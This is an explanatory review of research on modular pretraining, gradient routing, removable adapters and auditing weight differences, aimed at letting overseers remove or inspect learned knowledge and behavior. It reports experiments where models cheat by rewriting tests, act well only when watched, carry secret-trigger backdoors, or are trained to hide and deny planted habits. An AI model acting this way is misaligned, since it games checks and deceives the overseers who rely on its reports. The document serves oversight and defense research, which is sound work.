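A developer attaches an adapter after pretraining, so detaching it can't remove anything the base model learned during pretraining. To make that learning removable, the developer has to decide where the model will store it as the model learns. Gradient routing, which Ward and colleagues adapted to remove cheating, can do this. Most of the evidence is about knowledge of topics such as virology, and only a few experiments deal with what a model tends to do.

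### Choosing which weights learn from which data

In ordinary training, every weight can move a little in response to every example. Gradient routing leaves the model's prediction unchanged but restricts which weights respond. Each example i has a mask m_i with one number per weight, and the training step becomes

Δθ = −η · (m_i ⊙ ∇L_i),

which is the ordinary step with the gradient multiplied, entry by entry, by the mask. A mask of all ones gives ordinary training. If the mask is one in a single region and zero elsewhere, only that region learns from the example. The developer sets the masks from labels on the data and can delete the region after training.

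Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*, in a slightly different form that masks the signals traveling backward between layers. In one experiment, they pretrained a model with 303 million weights. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the learning signal pass through only one of the many numbers that make up the internal state in layers 6 to 18. Although they had routed only "California", that number became tied to a broader topic. After training, the words most closely tied to it included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

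Cloud and colleagues remove a topic by adding new neurons to the model, routing the topic to them during training and then deleting them. They tried a simplified version on a model with 0.7 billion weights, routing 20 words and word pieces such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine" to 80 existing neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, raising prediction error by 1.94 on ordinary web text and 1.69 on virology text. Brief further training on web text repaired most of the damage. After that and some retraining on two virology examples, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on web text, which is a difference in the intended direction but not a clean removal.

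*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method by masking the gradients of the weights, as in the formula above, instead of the backward signals. Masking the backward signals distorts what earlier layers learn and still lets some weights outside the region learn from the routed text. The new version, selective gradient masking, also switches the region off while the model trains on some of the text known to be unrelated to the topic, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.

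Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and routed articles labeled as biology, 3.7% of the text, to one attention head and 64 neurons in each layer. Deleting these left the model with less knowledge of biology than a model trained without the biology articles, probably because articles on medicine and chemistry also contain biology and filtering by label leaves them in. The method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. After the deletion, the model took 350 steps of fine-tuning to regain normal performance on biology, as many as a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles. A model edited after training with a standard unlearning method took 50.

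### The modules of GRAM

In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this approach to several removable topics at once. Their method is called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. It is meant to let a company serve a model with virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and the same model without it to everyone else. Each feed-forward layer contains a large core module E₁ and a small auxiliary module for each sensitive topic. The layer computes

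h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + ... + m_N E_N(h_in),

where h_in is the incoming internal state and each m is a switch set to 0 or 1. The core is always on. No trained router decides how much each module contributes, so deleting one module does not automatically strengthen the others, as it could in TrinityX.

Training alternates between general text and text on the sensitive topics. On a batch of virology text, the model predicts using both the core and the virology module. Training always updates the virology module, but updates the core and all other shared weights only with probability p_as, which Roland and colleagues call auxiliary spread. On a batch of general text, the model uses the core and, with probability p_cr (core robustness), one randomly chosen module. Training then updates every part the model used.

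### Measuring removal in units of training

Differences in prediction error are hard to compare across topics and model sizes, because each further reduction takes more training than the last. Roland and colleagues therefore convert errors into a compute ratio:

compute ratio = (training the baseline needs to reach the tested model's error) / (training the baseline needs to reach its own final error).

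The baseline is an ordinary model of the same size, trained on all the data. Suppose it trains for 10,000 steps, and its error on virology text is 2.6 at step 6,000 and 2.5 at the end. Another model with a virology error of 2.6 then has a compute ratio of 0.6 for virology, because the baseline reached that error after 60% of its training. To estimate how many steps the baseline would need to reach any given error, the researchers fit a curve of the form L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α) to its error L at step s. The curve keeps falling toward zero beyond the last training step, so a model that outperforms the fully trained baseline gets a ratio above 1.

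A ratio of 0.6 does not mean that the model has 60% of the baseline's knowledge of virology. Part of the error on any text comes from grammar and common words, which a model learns from other text. The ratio also depends on how good the baseline is. Larger models can have lower ratios on a removed topic than smaller models and still predict text about it better in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out in a summary of their work.

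The two probabilities involve trade-offs, which Roland and colleagues measured on a small model of children's stories. Letting the core learn from every batch on the sensitive topics improves everything the developer wants to keep, but it also makes removal less complete:

| Auxiliary spread | General text | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
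| 0 (core never learns from the topics) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 (core always learns from the topics) | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Core robustness controls how much the parts depend on one another. When it is set to zero, the core scores 0.98 on general text by itself but only 0.87 with a module switched on, because the modules were never trained on general text. At intermediate values, both scores are about 0.93. At one, the core always has a module beside it during training on general text, so it becomes dependent on modules and scores only 0.79 by itself. Riché and colleagues probably saw the same kind of dependence when they discarded inoculation adapters, but they had no comparable setting to control it. Roland and colleagues recommend moderate values for both probabilities.

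### Results on stories and dual-use topics

The story model has 26 million weights and was trained on two million stories covering 48 labeled topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each had their own module. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with data filtering, which trains a separate model from scratch for each combination of topics, and with LoRA adapters on a base model that never saw the four topics. They also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method, and the design from *DEMix Layers* (2021), an earlier system with one removable expert per domain.

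| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Data filtering directly shows the score a model should return to after selective removal. GRAM comes within 0.02 of that score in every column, with one training run instead of five. The score is well above zero because a model that has never seen a story about aliens can still write stories. In one sample, a boy wakes to a whirring noise outside his house. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots in the fields when the module was deleted. DEMix scores low on removed topics more because the model is weak than because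 removal succeeded. It has no core shared by all topics, so each expert had to learn basic language from its own small portion of the data.

Roland and colleagues next tested more realistic topics. They trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core. GRAM and LoRA both came close to data filtering on general text, retained topics and removed topics. With its virology module on, GRAM scored about 0.98 on virology, compared with about 0.95 for LoRA. Turning the module up from zero raised the virology score smoothly and left the score on general text at about 1. In sample sentences, deleting a module raised the error mainly on specialist words such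 as "viral" and "fission" and hardly at all on grammar.

To test whether the removal lasted, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from the removed topic, about half a million tokens, and kept the version that predicted the topic best. The fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt's removal, while GRAM, LoRA and data filtering resisted it about equally well. This is a weak attack, and the researchers expect that more data or computation would partly restore knowledge of the topic even in a model trained on filtered data.

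They then trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with more data for larger models, and tested the version that keeps only virology. At every size, GRAM and LoRA gave results close to those of data filtering. The gap between retained and removed topics grew with size, and larger models regained less of the removed topics after fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which transfers from other text, while larger ones learn more topic-specific material.

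The improvement in durability partly reflects the design of the test. The fine-tuning set stayed the same size while the training data grew, so its size relative to each topic's training text fell from roughly 22% for the smallest model to about 0.2% for the largest. The two largest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, which the researchers attribute to a change in how they grouped batches. In a check at 200 million weights, the same change raised the score on retained topics from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the score on removed topics almost unchanged.

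### Switching on several modules at once

GRAM and LoRA performed similarly with one topic switched on at a time, but differed when Roland and colleagues switched on all four. GRAM's virology score was the same as with the virology module alone, while the summed LoRA adapters got worse in every category. GRAM therefore comes closer to passing the additivity test, and one training run with four modules yields 16 usable combinations. It is surprising that the modules combine this well, because GRAM never had more than one on during this training.

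Roland and colleagues don't know why GRAM's modules combine better. The shape of the modules is probably not the reason. In a separate comparison at 100 million weights, GRAM scored about the same with LoRA adapters as with small feed-forward modules, although that comparison did not test several modules at once. One possible explanation is that GRAM's core was trained on general text with randomly chosen modules switched on, so it learned to function with them active. The LoRA adapters that combined less well were added to a frozen core that had never been trained with any adapter.

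The result may not carry over to values. A sentence rarely requires knowledge of both virology and Lisp, so the module for one can learn to contribute little when the other is needed. An honesty module and a tone module would both affect nearly every answer, so they would have many more chances to interfere with each other.

### Why unlabeled text can settle in the right module

The other large difference appeared when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half of the training data for models with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabeled half as general text, so the core learned any virology in it. GRAM switched on every module for unlabeled batches and updated all weights. With all four modules deleted, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed topics was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM scored slightly lower than filtering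 on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99.

This works even though the core is free to learn virology from unlabeled papers. Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation they call absorption. Labeled papers first build features for virology in the virology module. When an unlabeled virology paper arrives, those features already help to predict it, so less error remains for the core to learn from, as with an inoculation adapter. Training on the paper may also strengthen the module's existing features more than it creates new ones in the core.

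For this to happen, the module has to be active when the model processes the unlabeled text. Cloud and colleagues found no such benefit with DEMix, where only one expert per layer is used for each prediction. The expert for general text receives the unlabeled examples and has to learn them by itself.

Shilov and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained small models on English and Spanish stories and routed the Spanish text to a removable region. When they showed a trained model text in both languages without routing it, the Spanish text still mostly changed that region. They also measured how much unlabeled Spanish leaked into the rest of the model. One model saw 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, but after they deleted the region, it knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million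 to 64 million weights.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) achieves separation without blocking any updates to the shared weights. Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, every article activates 500 shared neurons and its own random selection of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. The shared neurons receive conflicting updates from all the other articles, while an article's own selection is disturbed much less and learns its particular facts first, which leaves little error to drive updates to the shared neurons. When they replaced an article's selection with that of the most similar article, the model lost facts unique to the original article but kept facts that also appeared in others. The resulting model closely matched one retrained without the article.

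Absorption is a less certain explanation for GRAM's advantage, because Roland and colleagues did not test the mechanism directly. They also hid labels at random, whereas real labeling errors follow patterns. If a classifier missed every virology paper written in an unusual style, the module would have no labeled examples of that style to start from.

### The problem of instruction-tuning

These pretraining results all measure how well a model predicts text. None of the models had been post-trained, and Roland and colleagues list instruction-tuning a GRAM model as an unsolved problem. Post-training could strengthen or weaken the separation. If the developer tunes the model with all modules on, the shared weights may learn to answer virology questions without the virology module. If the developer tunes it with the modules off, the model may not learn to use them when it follows instructions.

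The obvious precaution of freezing the shared weights may not be practical. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) describes post-training separate experts for skills such as mathematics, code and tool use. Freezing all shared weights works in pretraining but failed in post-training, so the researchers let each expert change its own copy of the shared layers and then averaged the copies. After this averaging, an overseer could no longer undo one expert's training by deleting its module, because part of that training would remain in the averaged layers.

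Anthropic collaborated on GRAM but has not applied it to any Claude model or tested it at the scale of its largest models. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

### Whether a value can be routed

GRAM needs text about a topic to train the module and a large amount of other text to train the core. Both are easy to find for virology. For honesty, there is no obvious source of other text, since almost anything a person writes is more or less honest. If a developer labels all honest writing, the module has to learn most of the language. If the developer labels only passages where honesty is clearly at stake, such as someone admitting a mistake, the module may learn little more than how people apologize.

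Absorption might widen the effect of a narrow label like this, as it did with "California". But in the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, whatever many sources have in common collects in the shared neurons, which is why removing one article leaves general knowledge intact. This suggests that a value found in every kind of text would tend to collect there too, making it harder to confine to one module.

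Unwanted behavior is easier to route when it occurs in separate, identifiable episodes. Cloud and colleagues tested this with a small network that moved around a grid of 25 squares and could finish on a square called Diamond or one called Ghost. They wanted it to choose Diamond but could see which square it reached only in some episodes, and the network could tell which ones. When they penalized a network for reaching Ghost, it learned to avoid Ghost when observed and to head for a nearby Ghost otherwise. With gradient routing, each observed episode trained only the module for the square the network reached, while unobserved episodes trained the whole network. Using the Diamond module alone then produced the wanted behavior even in unobserved episodes. Gradient routing with 5% of squares under observation did about as well as the alternatives did with 30%.

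This tests behavior rather than knowledge, and the behavior resembles acting well only when watched, which overseers worry about. But it is a toy problem, and Cloud and colleagues note that deleting a module from a more complex network may not leave coherent behavior.

Ward and colleagues applied the same principle to language models, in post-training instead of pretraining. They added two adapters to a frozen model and used an automatic monitor to flag cheating. Flagged attempts trained only the adapter meant for removal, at double strength, while all other attempts trained both. The monitor didn't affect the reward, so training didn't reward the model for evading it. In the arithmetic task, an 8-billion-parameter model could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answers, and the monitor detected only one way of doing so. Penalizing flagged attempts taught the model a different cheat,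 which it used about 26% of the time. When flagged attempts trained only the removable adapter, detaching it cut cheating from as much as 38% of attempts to almost none. When the researchers trained both adapters on every attempt, removing one still left cheating at about 22%.

Ward and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight model on coding examples, half of which contained cheating, and labeled only a fifth of the cheating examples. When prompted to cheat, the model trained with routing did so on none of 99 tasks, while the original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30%. Routing also did better than an inoculation adapter trained on the labeled examples alone. However, each method had only one training run, and a model that ignores an instruction to cheat is also ignoring its user. Routing can fail if useful skills end up in the adapter meant for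 removal, or if the unlabeled cheating differs too much from the labeled cheating.

These experiments route behavior that the developer wants to delete. None of them tried to keep a wanted value in its own module, but a developer could do this by labeling each update by its source instead of its subject. In reinforcement learning, the developer knows which reward produced an update and could send every update from an honesty reward to one module. The module would have a clear training record, but it would contain whatever raised the honesty reward, including any tricks for sounding honest.

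## Inspecting a separate weight difference

A component with a clear training record can still contain something its label doesn't suggest, so an overseer needs ways to look inside it. Asking the model questions may not be enough. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained adapters whose effects appear only after a cue. One makes the model mention basketball in its answers, but only if the user's message starts with "Your SEP code is 432". A tester who doesn't know the code could question the model for days without seeing this behavior.

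The adapter's file contains the weight difference behind this habit whether or not anyone types the code. An auditor who has the difference on its own can compare it with others, break it into parts, and switch it on and off to see what changes inside the model. In a model with one shared set of weights, the auditor can still subtract an earlier checkpoint, but the result combines everything training changed since then.

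Most tests of these methods use planted behaviors, which researchers train into a model on purpose so that they have a known right answer to score against. Planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones nobody intended.

### Classifying adapters by their geometry

If adapters trained toward the same objective change the weights in similar ways, a classifier could recognize the objective without running the model. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested this on 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, all with planted objectives. Ten healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning on good answers. Eight came from DPO with the harmlessness preferences reversed, so that training favored the harmful answer in each pair, and six came from DPO with the helpfulness preferences reversed. Paul made ten more without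 training, by computing a direction linked to weaker refusals or to sycophancy and writing it into the adapter's matrices. The other four were left over from a pilot.

For each matrix that an adapter changes, Paul measured the size of the change, how evenly it spreads over directions, and how closely its main directions match those of an average healthy adapter. A simple classifier combined these measurements. Its performance is given as AUC, the chance that it ranks a random adapter of the kind it is meant to detect above a random adapter of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect classifier gets 1, and one that always ranks them backwards gets 0.

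The classifier distinguished every kind of adapter from every other, including the two DPO objectives, with an AUC of 1.00. Its drift score also rose with the number of training steps, with a rank correlation of 0.976 for reversed harmlessness and 1.000 for reversed helpfulness, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely. The size of the change showed how long an adapter had trained, but only the change's shape and direction revealed the objective.

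These perfect scores come from a test set with only two to five adapters of each kind, and the test was probably easy. The DPO adapters for one objective shared a random seed and differed mainly in the number of steps, so the classifier had probably been trained on adapters very similar to those in the test set. The healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning and most of the harmful ones from DPO, so a classifier could separate them by training method without detecting anything about harm. The comparison between the two DPO objectives avoids this last problem.

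The drift score was less closely linked to behavior. Across 24 adapters, it had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the share of 330 harmful requests that the model complied with. Healthy adapters scored around 0.001 and DPO adapters around 0.999, so the correlation mostly reflects which of the two groups an adapter belongs to. Models with reversed harmlessness complied with 26.6% of the requests on average, compared with 11.2% for healthy ones. Models with reversed helpfulness complied with 15.3%, even though their drift scores were just as high. An auditor therefore can't tell from a high drift score which kind of harm to test for.

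The classifier failed completely when Paul trained it on healthy and DPO adapters and then tested it on the adapters made without training. It gave every one of them a lower drift score than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. This result is hard to interpret because the model no longer wrote coherent text with those adapters at any strength Paul tried. The classifier might not fail in the same way on working adapters from a different training method. Still, a developer using such a monitor would have to calibrate it separately for each training method. Paul also didn't test adapters trained toward two objectives at once, so it is unknown whether their signatures would simply add.

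Classifiers of this kind have to look at the product BA, since the two matrices in a LoRA file are not unique. For any invertible matrix M with r rows and columns,

(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA,

so endlessly many pairs of matrices describe the same change. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, first convert each adapter to a standard form, and a trained network then predicts the adapter's attributes and its performance from the weights alone. They report strong results on collections of language and vision adapters, but the targets are attributes and task performance, and it isn't clear that dispositions would be as easy to read.

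### Splitting a difference into singular components

A classifier can only give an adapter one of the labels it has learned. To look for something unknown, an auditor can break the difference into parts with singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple ones:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + ...

For an input x, each part takes the component of x along the direction v, multiplies it by σ, and outputs the result along the direction u. The numbers σ are the singular values, in decreasing order. The v directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the u directions. If a difference has singular values of 10, 2 and 1, their squares add up to 105, and the first part accounts for 100 of that, or 95%. Keeping only this part gives the rank-1 matrix closest to the difference.

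In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer and track how closely the model's internal states line up with them. They use ordinary conversations to set a normal range for each direction and flag anything outside it. They tested this method on models with planted backdoors that make them stop refusing requests when a prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine setups, the method flagged at least 93% of the answers to prompts with the trigger, and in the ninth it flagged 67%. It falsely flagged less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The method needs no example of the trigger in advance.

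Zhong and Raghunathan also examined three released models in which they had planted nothing: OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model, collected the ten highest- and ten lowest-scoring for each direction, and had a language model summarize what these had in common. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, but for only one or two in each of the other models. In a follow-up test with 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

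The directions come from the weights alone, but Zhong and Raghunathan could interpret them only through the sampled conversations. Their audit therefore can't find a behavior that never occurs in the sample, such as a backdoor whose trigger nobody used.

Interpreting the directions without any conversations has worked less well. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) examines adapters for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. These adapters teach a skill rather than a value.

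The strongest singular directions translated into the game's commands, but a match was not evidence of anything specific, because for every adapter most of the command words ranked first for some direction in some layer. Switching off parts of one adapter was more informative. The model did as well with only the adapter's feed-forward changes active as with the whole adapter. With only the attention changes active, it still won 77% of 60 games, but its score for following one rule fell from 90% to 7%.

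### Hidden habits in AuditBench

An auditor may also hope that a hidden behavior and the training that conceals it fall into different singular components. To test this, an auditor could use the models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which are 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. Most of the behaviors are dispositions, such as flattering the user or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behavior, Sheshadri and colleagues trained two models on conversations that demonstrate it and two on invented documents that describe it. They then froze the adapter trained on the behavior, trained a second adapter to stop the model from admitting the behavior, and added the two together.

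A language model agent investigates each model by questioning it and submits ten guesses about its behavior. With chat alone, the agent named the right behavior in 35.5% of runs. The rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, in which an auxiliary model writes many text openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that read internal states did worse. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger of two kinds of denial training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. None of these tools compares the audited model with its base model.

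Singular value truncation does make that comparison. It reduces each matrix in the weight difference to its strongest component and adds the result to the base model. The resulting model answers 15 questions that invite a confession, and GPT-5 makes ten guesses from the answers. This exposed the planted behavior in 85% to 98% of runs on models trained with documents, but only 18% to 38% on models trained with conversations. These rates aren't directly comparable with those of Sheshadri and colleagues, who used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator.

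The researchers who tried truncation suspect that the strongest component holds the habit and the weaker ones hold the denial, but they call this explanation speculative and know of no strong theoretical reason why training would separate behaviors this way. Even if training does separate them, truncation can at best restore the model to its state before the denial training, and models trained with conversations rarely confessed even at that stage. The benchmark also suits the method because each model has a single hidden habit. On a model with 52 planted habits, keeping one component exposed none, and keeping two or three components exposed three habits.

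If the two AuditBench adapters were stored in separate files, an overseer could detach the denial adapter and recover the exact model that existed before the denial training. With only the sum of the adapters, the overseer has to use truncation to guess how to separate them.

### Comparing activations in the two models

Activation transfer is used to find the parts of a model that produce a new behavior, which are not always the parts that changed most. It runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same prompt, copies the output of one part of the base model into the fine-tuned one, and checks whether the answer changes. A search then combines the parts that have the largest effect and rejects any that affect results on a control test of science questions.

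A trial of this method used a Qwen2.5 7B model with an adapter that planted another behavior, giving bad medical advice. The adapted model answered 3 of 36 medical questions safely, and the base model answered 30 safely. Copying 17 attention heads, the parts that pass information between tokens, raised the adapted model's safe answers to 27. The size of the adapter's changes to a part poorly predicted how much that part mattered (rank correlation −0.17). On a Llama model of similar size, the same procedure raised safe answers from 3 of 30 to 19, but only after an adjustment to the search.

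The trial was exploratory, with one training run per model and a language model as judge. Copying the heads also shifted scores on the science control, so part of the improvement on the search's own measure may not be specific to medicine. A more basic drawback for auditing is that the search needs questions that already bring out the bad behavior, so it can only locate problems that are already known.

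Text unrelated to a trained behavior can be enough to find it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 web passages through a fine-tuned model and its base model, and averaged the difference between their internal states at each of the first five tokens. They translated the average difference into words and also amplified it while the fine-tuned model answered ordinary requests. When they did this with a model trained on false facts about baking, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista with text about cakes.

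A GPT-5 agent received these results and could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the broad training objective for 91% of 33 planted models. An agent with only chat access identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Twenty of the 33 models had learned false facts, which are a form of knowledge, and six had emergent misalignment.

The traces depend on narrow training data. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the topic. Broad chat training left few or no traces. This is a problem for value components, because training broad enough to instill a value would probably make the component harder to read. A component trained on a narrow set of examples is easy to read, but it may contain only a narrow habit, as with Anthropic's training on ethical dilemmas.

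### Models trained to describe their own changes

Another option is to have the model report what changed. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 small adapters, each with its own hidden topic and trigger code. They trained another adapter on 4,660 of these to answer "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the remaining 100. Without the trigger, its answers on Qwen3 4B scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.21 when they asked the model directly. A version trained to report the trigger code failed in all 100 cases, and the topic version was nearly useless on adapters that contained news stories.

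Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, broadened the training to nearly 600 models with many kinds of planted behavior. The investigator agent succeeded in 59% of runs on AuditBench when it used the resulting adapter. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best one, so the lead may be very small. The adapter was also tested on a model with 52 planted habits, all serving a hidden goal of pleasing a reward model. It got the model to report 16 of the habits but never the goal. The model also often reported behaviors it didn't have, usually ones from the adapter's training set.

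In two experiments, Shenoy and colleagues planted the same behavior in either the base model or an added adapter, and it was harder to bring out from the base model. Reports of the behavior appeared in 22% and 26% of the model's answers when it came from the adapter, but in only 8% and 10% when it was already in the base model.

In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) ran a rare test on behaviors they had not planted. They collected 213 public adapters, many with aims unrelated to safety, and measured how each one changed the model's compliance with harmful requests. They then trained a describing module to identify whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category of harm. Their version of the module receives the base model's output and the adapter's output as separate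 inputs, so it works only if the adapter has its own branch.

| Base model | Test | Always the commonest answer | Simple classifier on internal states | Ordinary describing adapter | Separate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | New adapters | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | New adapters | 53.7% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | New adapters and new harms | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
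| Gemma 3 12B | New adapters and new harms | 51.0% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

The accuracies are modest, and in the last row the module barely beats a constant guess. But keeping the two outputs separate seems to help. When Yoshida and colleagues added them together before feeding them to the module on Qwen3, a stricter score, which counts each of five degrees of change equally, fell from 32.5 to 17.5 on new adapters and new harms. This is fairly direct evidence that a weight difference for a disposition is easier to inspect when it is kept separate.

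### From one adapter to the assembled model

At each matrix, the length of the adapter's contribution Δx is at most σ₁ times the length of the input x. A rank-16 adapter on a matrix with 4,096 outputs can change the output in at most 16 independent directions. Neither limit depends on the prompt or on which other adapters are attached, so an auditor can rule out some direct effects even for triggers that nobody has found. But these limits don't bound the change in behavior, because a small contribution in one layer can have large effects in later ones.

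An adapter's behavior also depends on which other adapters are in the model, because they change the inputs it receives. Testing the adapter with only the base model therefore misses these interactions, and the results apply only to the version of the base model that the auditor used.

In AuditBench, for example, models with only the behavior adapter attached often admit their habit when asked. An auditor who examined that adapter alone could describe the habit correctly but miss that the model with both adapters conceals it, because the concealment comes from the second adapter. Examining the second adapter on the base model might not reveal the concealment either, since Sheshadri and colleagues trained it with the first one attached, and the base model has no such habit to conceal.

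## Tracing a behavior to the training stage that produced it

When an overseer finds a bad behavior in a finished model, the next step is to find the training stage that caused it. This is a counterfactual question about how the model would behave now if that stage had not taken place. Retraining without the stage would answer it directly but takes a lot of compute, and each of the methods that use less compute relies on assumptions. When stages interact, even perfect measurements don't determine how much each one contributed.

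### Two stages and four measurements

Suppose a model flatters users in 10% of its answers before post-training. With stage A alone the rate is 12%, with stage B alone it is 14%, and with both it is 40%. Each stage's contribution then depends on whether the other is already there:

| Stage | Added first | Added last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 − 10 = 2 | 40 − 14 = 26 | 14 |
| B | 14 − 10 = 4 | 40 − 12 = 28 | 16 |

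Together the stages raise flattery by 30 percentage points, but the "added first" figures sum to only 6 and the "added last" figures sum to 54. Each stage's "added last" figure is 24 points higher than its "added first" figure because of the interaction between the stages. The last column gives the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a participant's contribution over every possible order. It gives each stage half of the interaction, so the two values, 14 and 16, sum to 30.

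The right figure depends on the decision. Removing A from the finished model should lower flattery by 26 points, while adding A by itself should raise it by 2. The Shapley value of 14 points is a reasonable way to divide blame between two teams, but adding or removing A never changes the rate by that amount.

If the developer trained A and then B in one set of weights, saved checkpoints give three of the four rates. The 14% rate for B alone is missing, because B was trained on a model that already contained A. If A and B are instead adapters trained separately on the base model, an overseer can detach A and measure B alone. Separate storage therefore makes all four measurements possible, but they don't determine how to divide credit for the 24 points that appear only when both stages are present, and splitting those points equally is a convention.

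Two stages can also duplicate each other's effect. If either stage alone raised flattery to 40%, and both together also raised it to 40%, removing just one would change nothing. Each would get an "added last" credit of zero, even though together they caused the whole increase.

### Estimating a stage's effect without retraining

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, call this problem accountability attribution. They define the effect of a stage S as

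effect of S = γ(θ_final) − γ(θ_final if S had been skipped),

where γ is a score for the model's behavior on a test example. All other stages still take place, so in the example above this is the "added last" figure.

Their method estimates the second term from a detailed record of the original training run. Skipping a single training step changes the weights at that moment by exactly the size of the update. Later steps then shrink or enlarge this gap. For a model with one weight and the simplest kind of training, each later step turns the gap e into

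e_next = (1 − η(h + λ)) · e,

where η is the learning rate, h is the curvature of the loss and λ is the weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. With η = 0.1, h = 2 and no weight decay, every step multiplies the gap by 0.8, and about 11% of it is left after ten steps. Where the loss curves the other way, with h = −2, the factor is 1.2 and the gap grows sixfold.

In a real model, h is a large matrix. Most training also uses momentum, so each step repeats part of the earlier steps from a running total called the velocity. Skipping a step changes both the weights and the velocity, so Zhang and colleagues track the gaps in both together. The learning rate sets the size of the original gap and affects how every later step changes it. At the end, the method multiplies the remaining gap in the weights by the gradient of γ. The gap doesn't depend on the test question, so an auditor can compute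 it once and reuse it for any behavior with a suitable score.

A stage's score is the sum of the scores of its steps, which leaves out interactions between them. If an auditor treated A and B as one long stage, accurate scores of 26 and 28 would sum to 54, although skipping both lowers flattery by only 30 points. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error is at most

(C/2) · D² · e^(2ηΛT),

where D is the total size of the skipped updates, Λ measures how unstable the training is, T is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training, and C collects the remaining factors. The estimates should therefore be best for small, late stages, which suits post-training better than pretraining.

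The experiments concern classification skills, and none of them tests a value. In one, the training data for recognizing handwritten digits contained a single 4, and the method correctly gave the step with that image a large positive effect on recognizing 4s. Zhang and colleagues also trained models in three stages, retrained them with one stage missing, and correlated the estimated effects with the real ones across test examples:

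| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Hair color in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The hair-color results fit the prediction that later stages are easier, but the X-ray results don't. A high correlation doesn't show that the estimates are the right size, because the correlation would be perfect even if every estimate were half the true effect.

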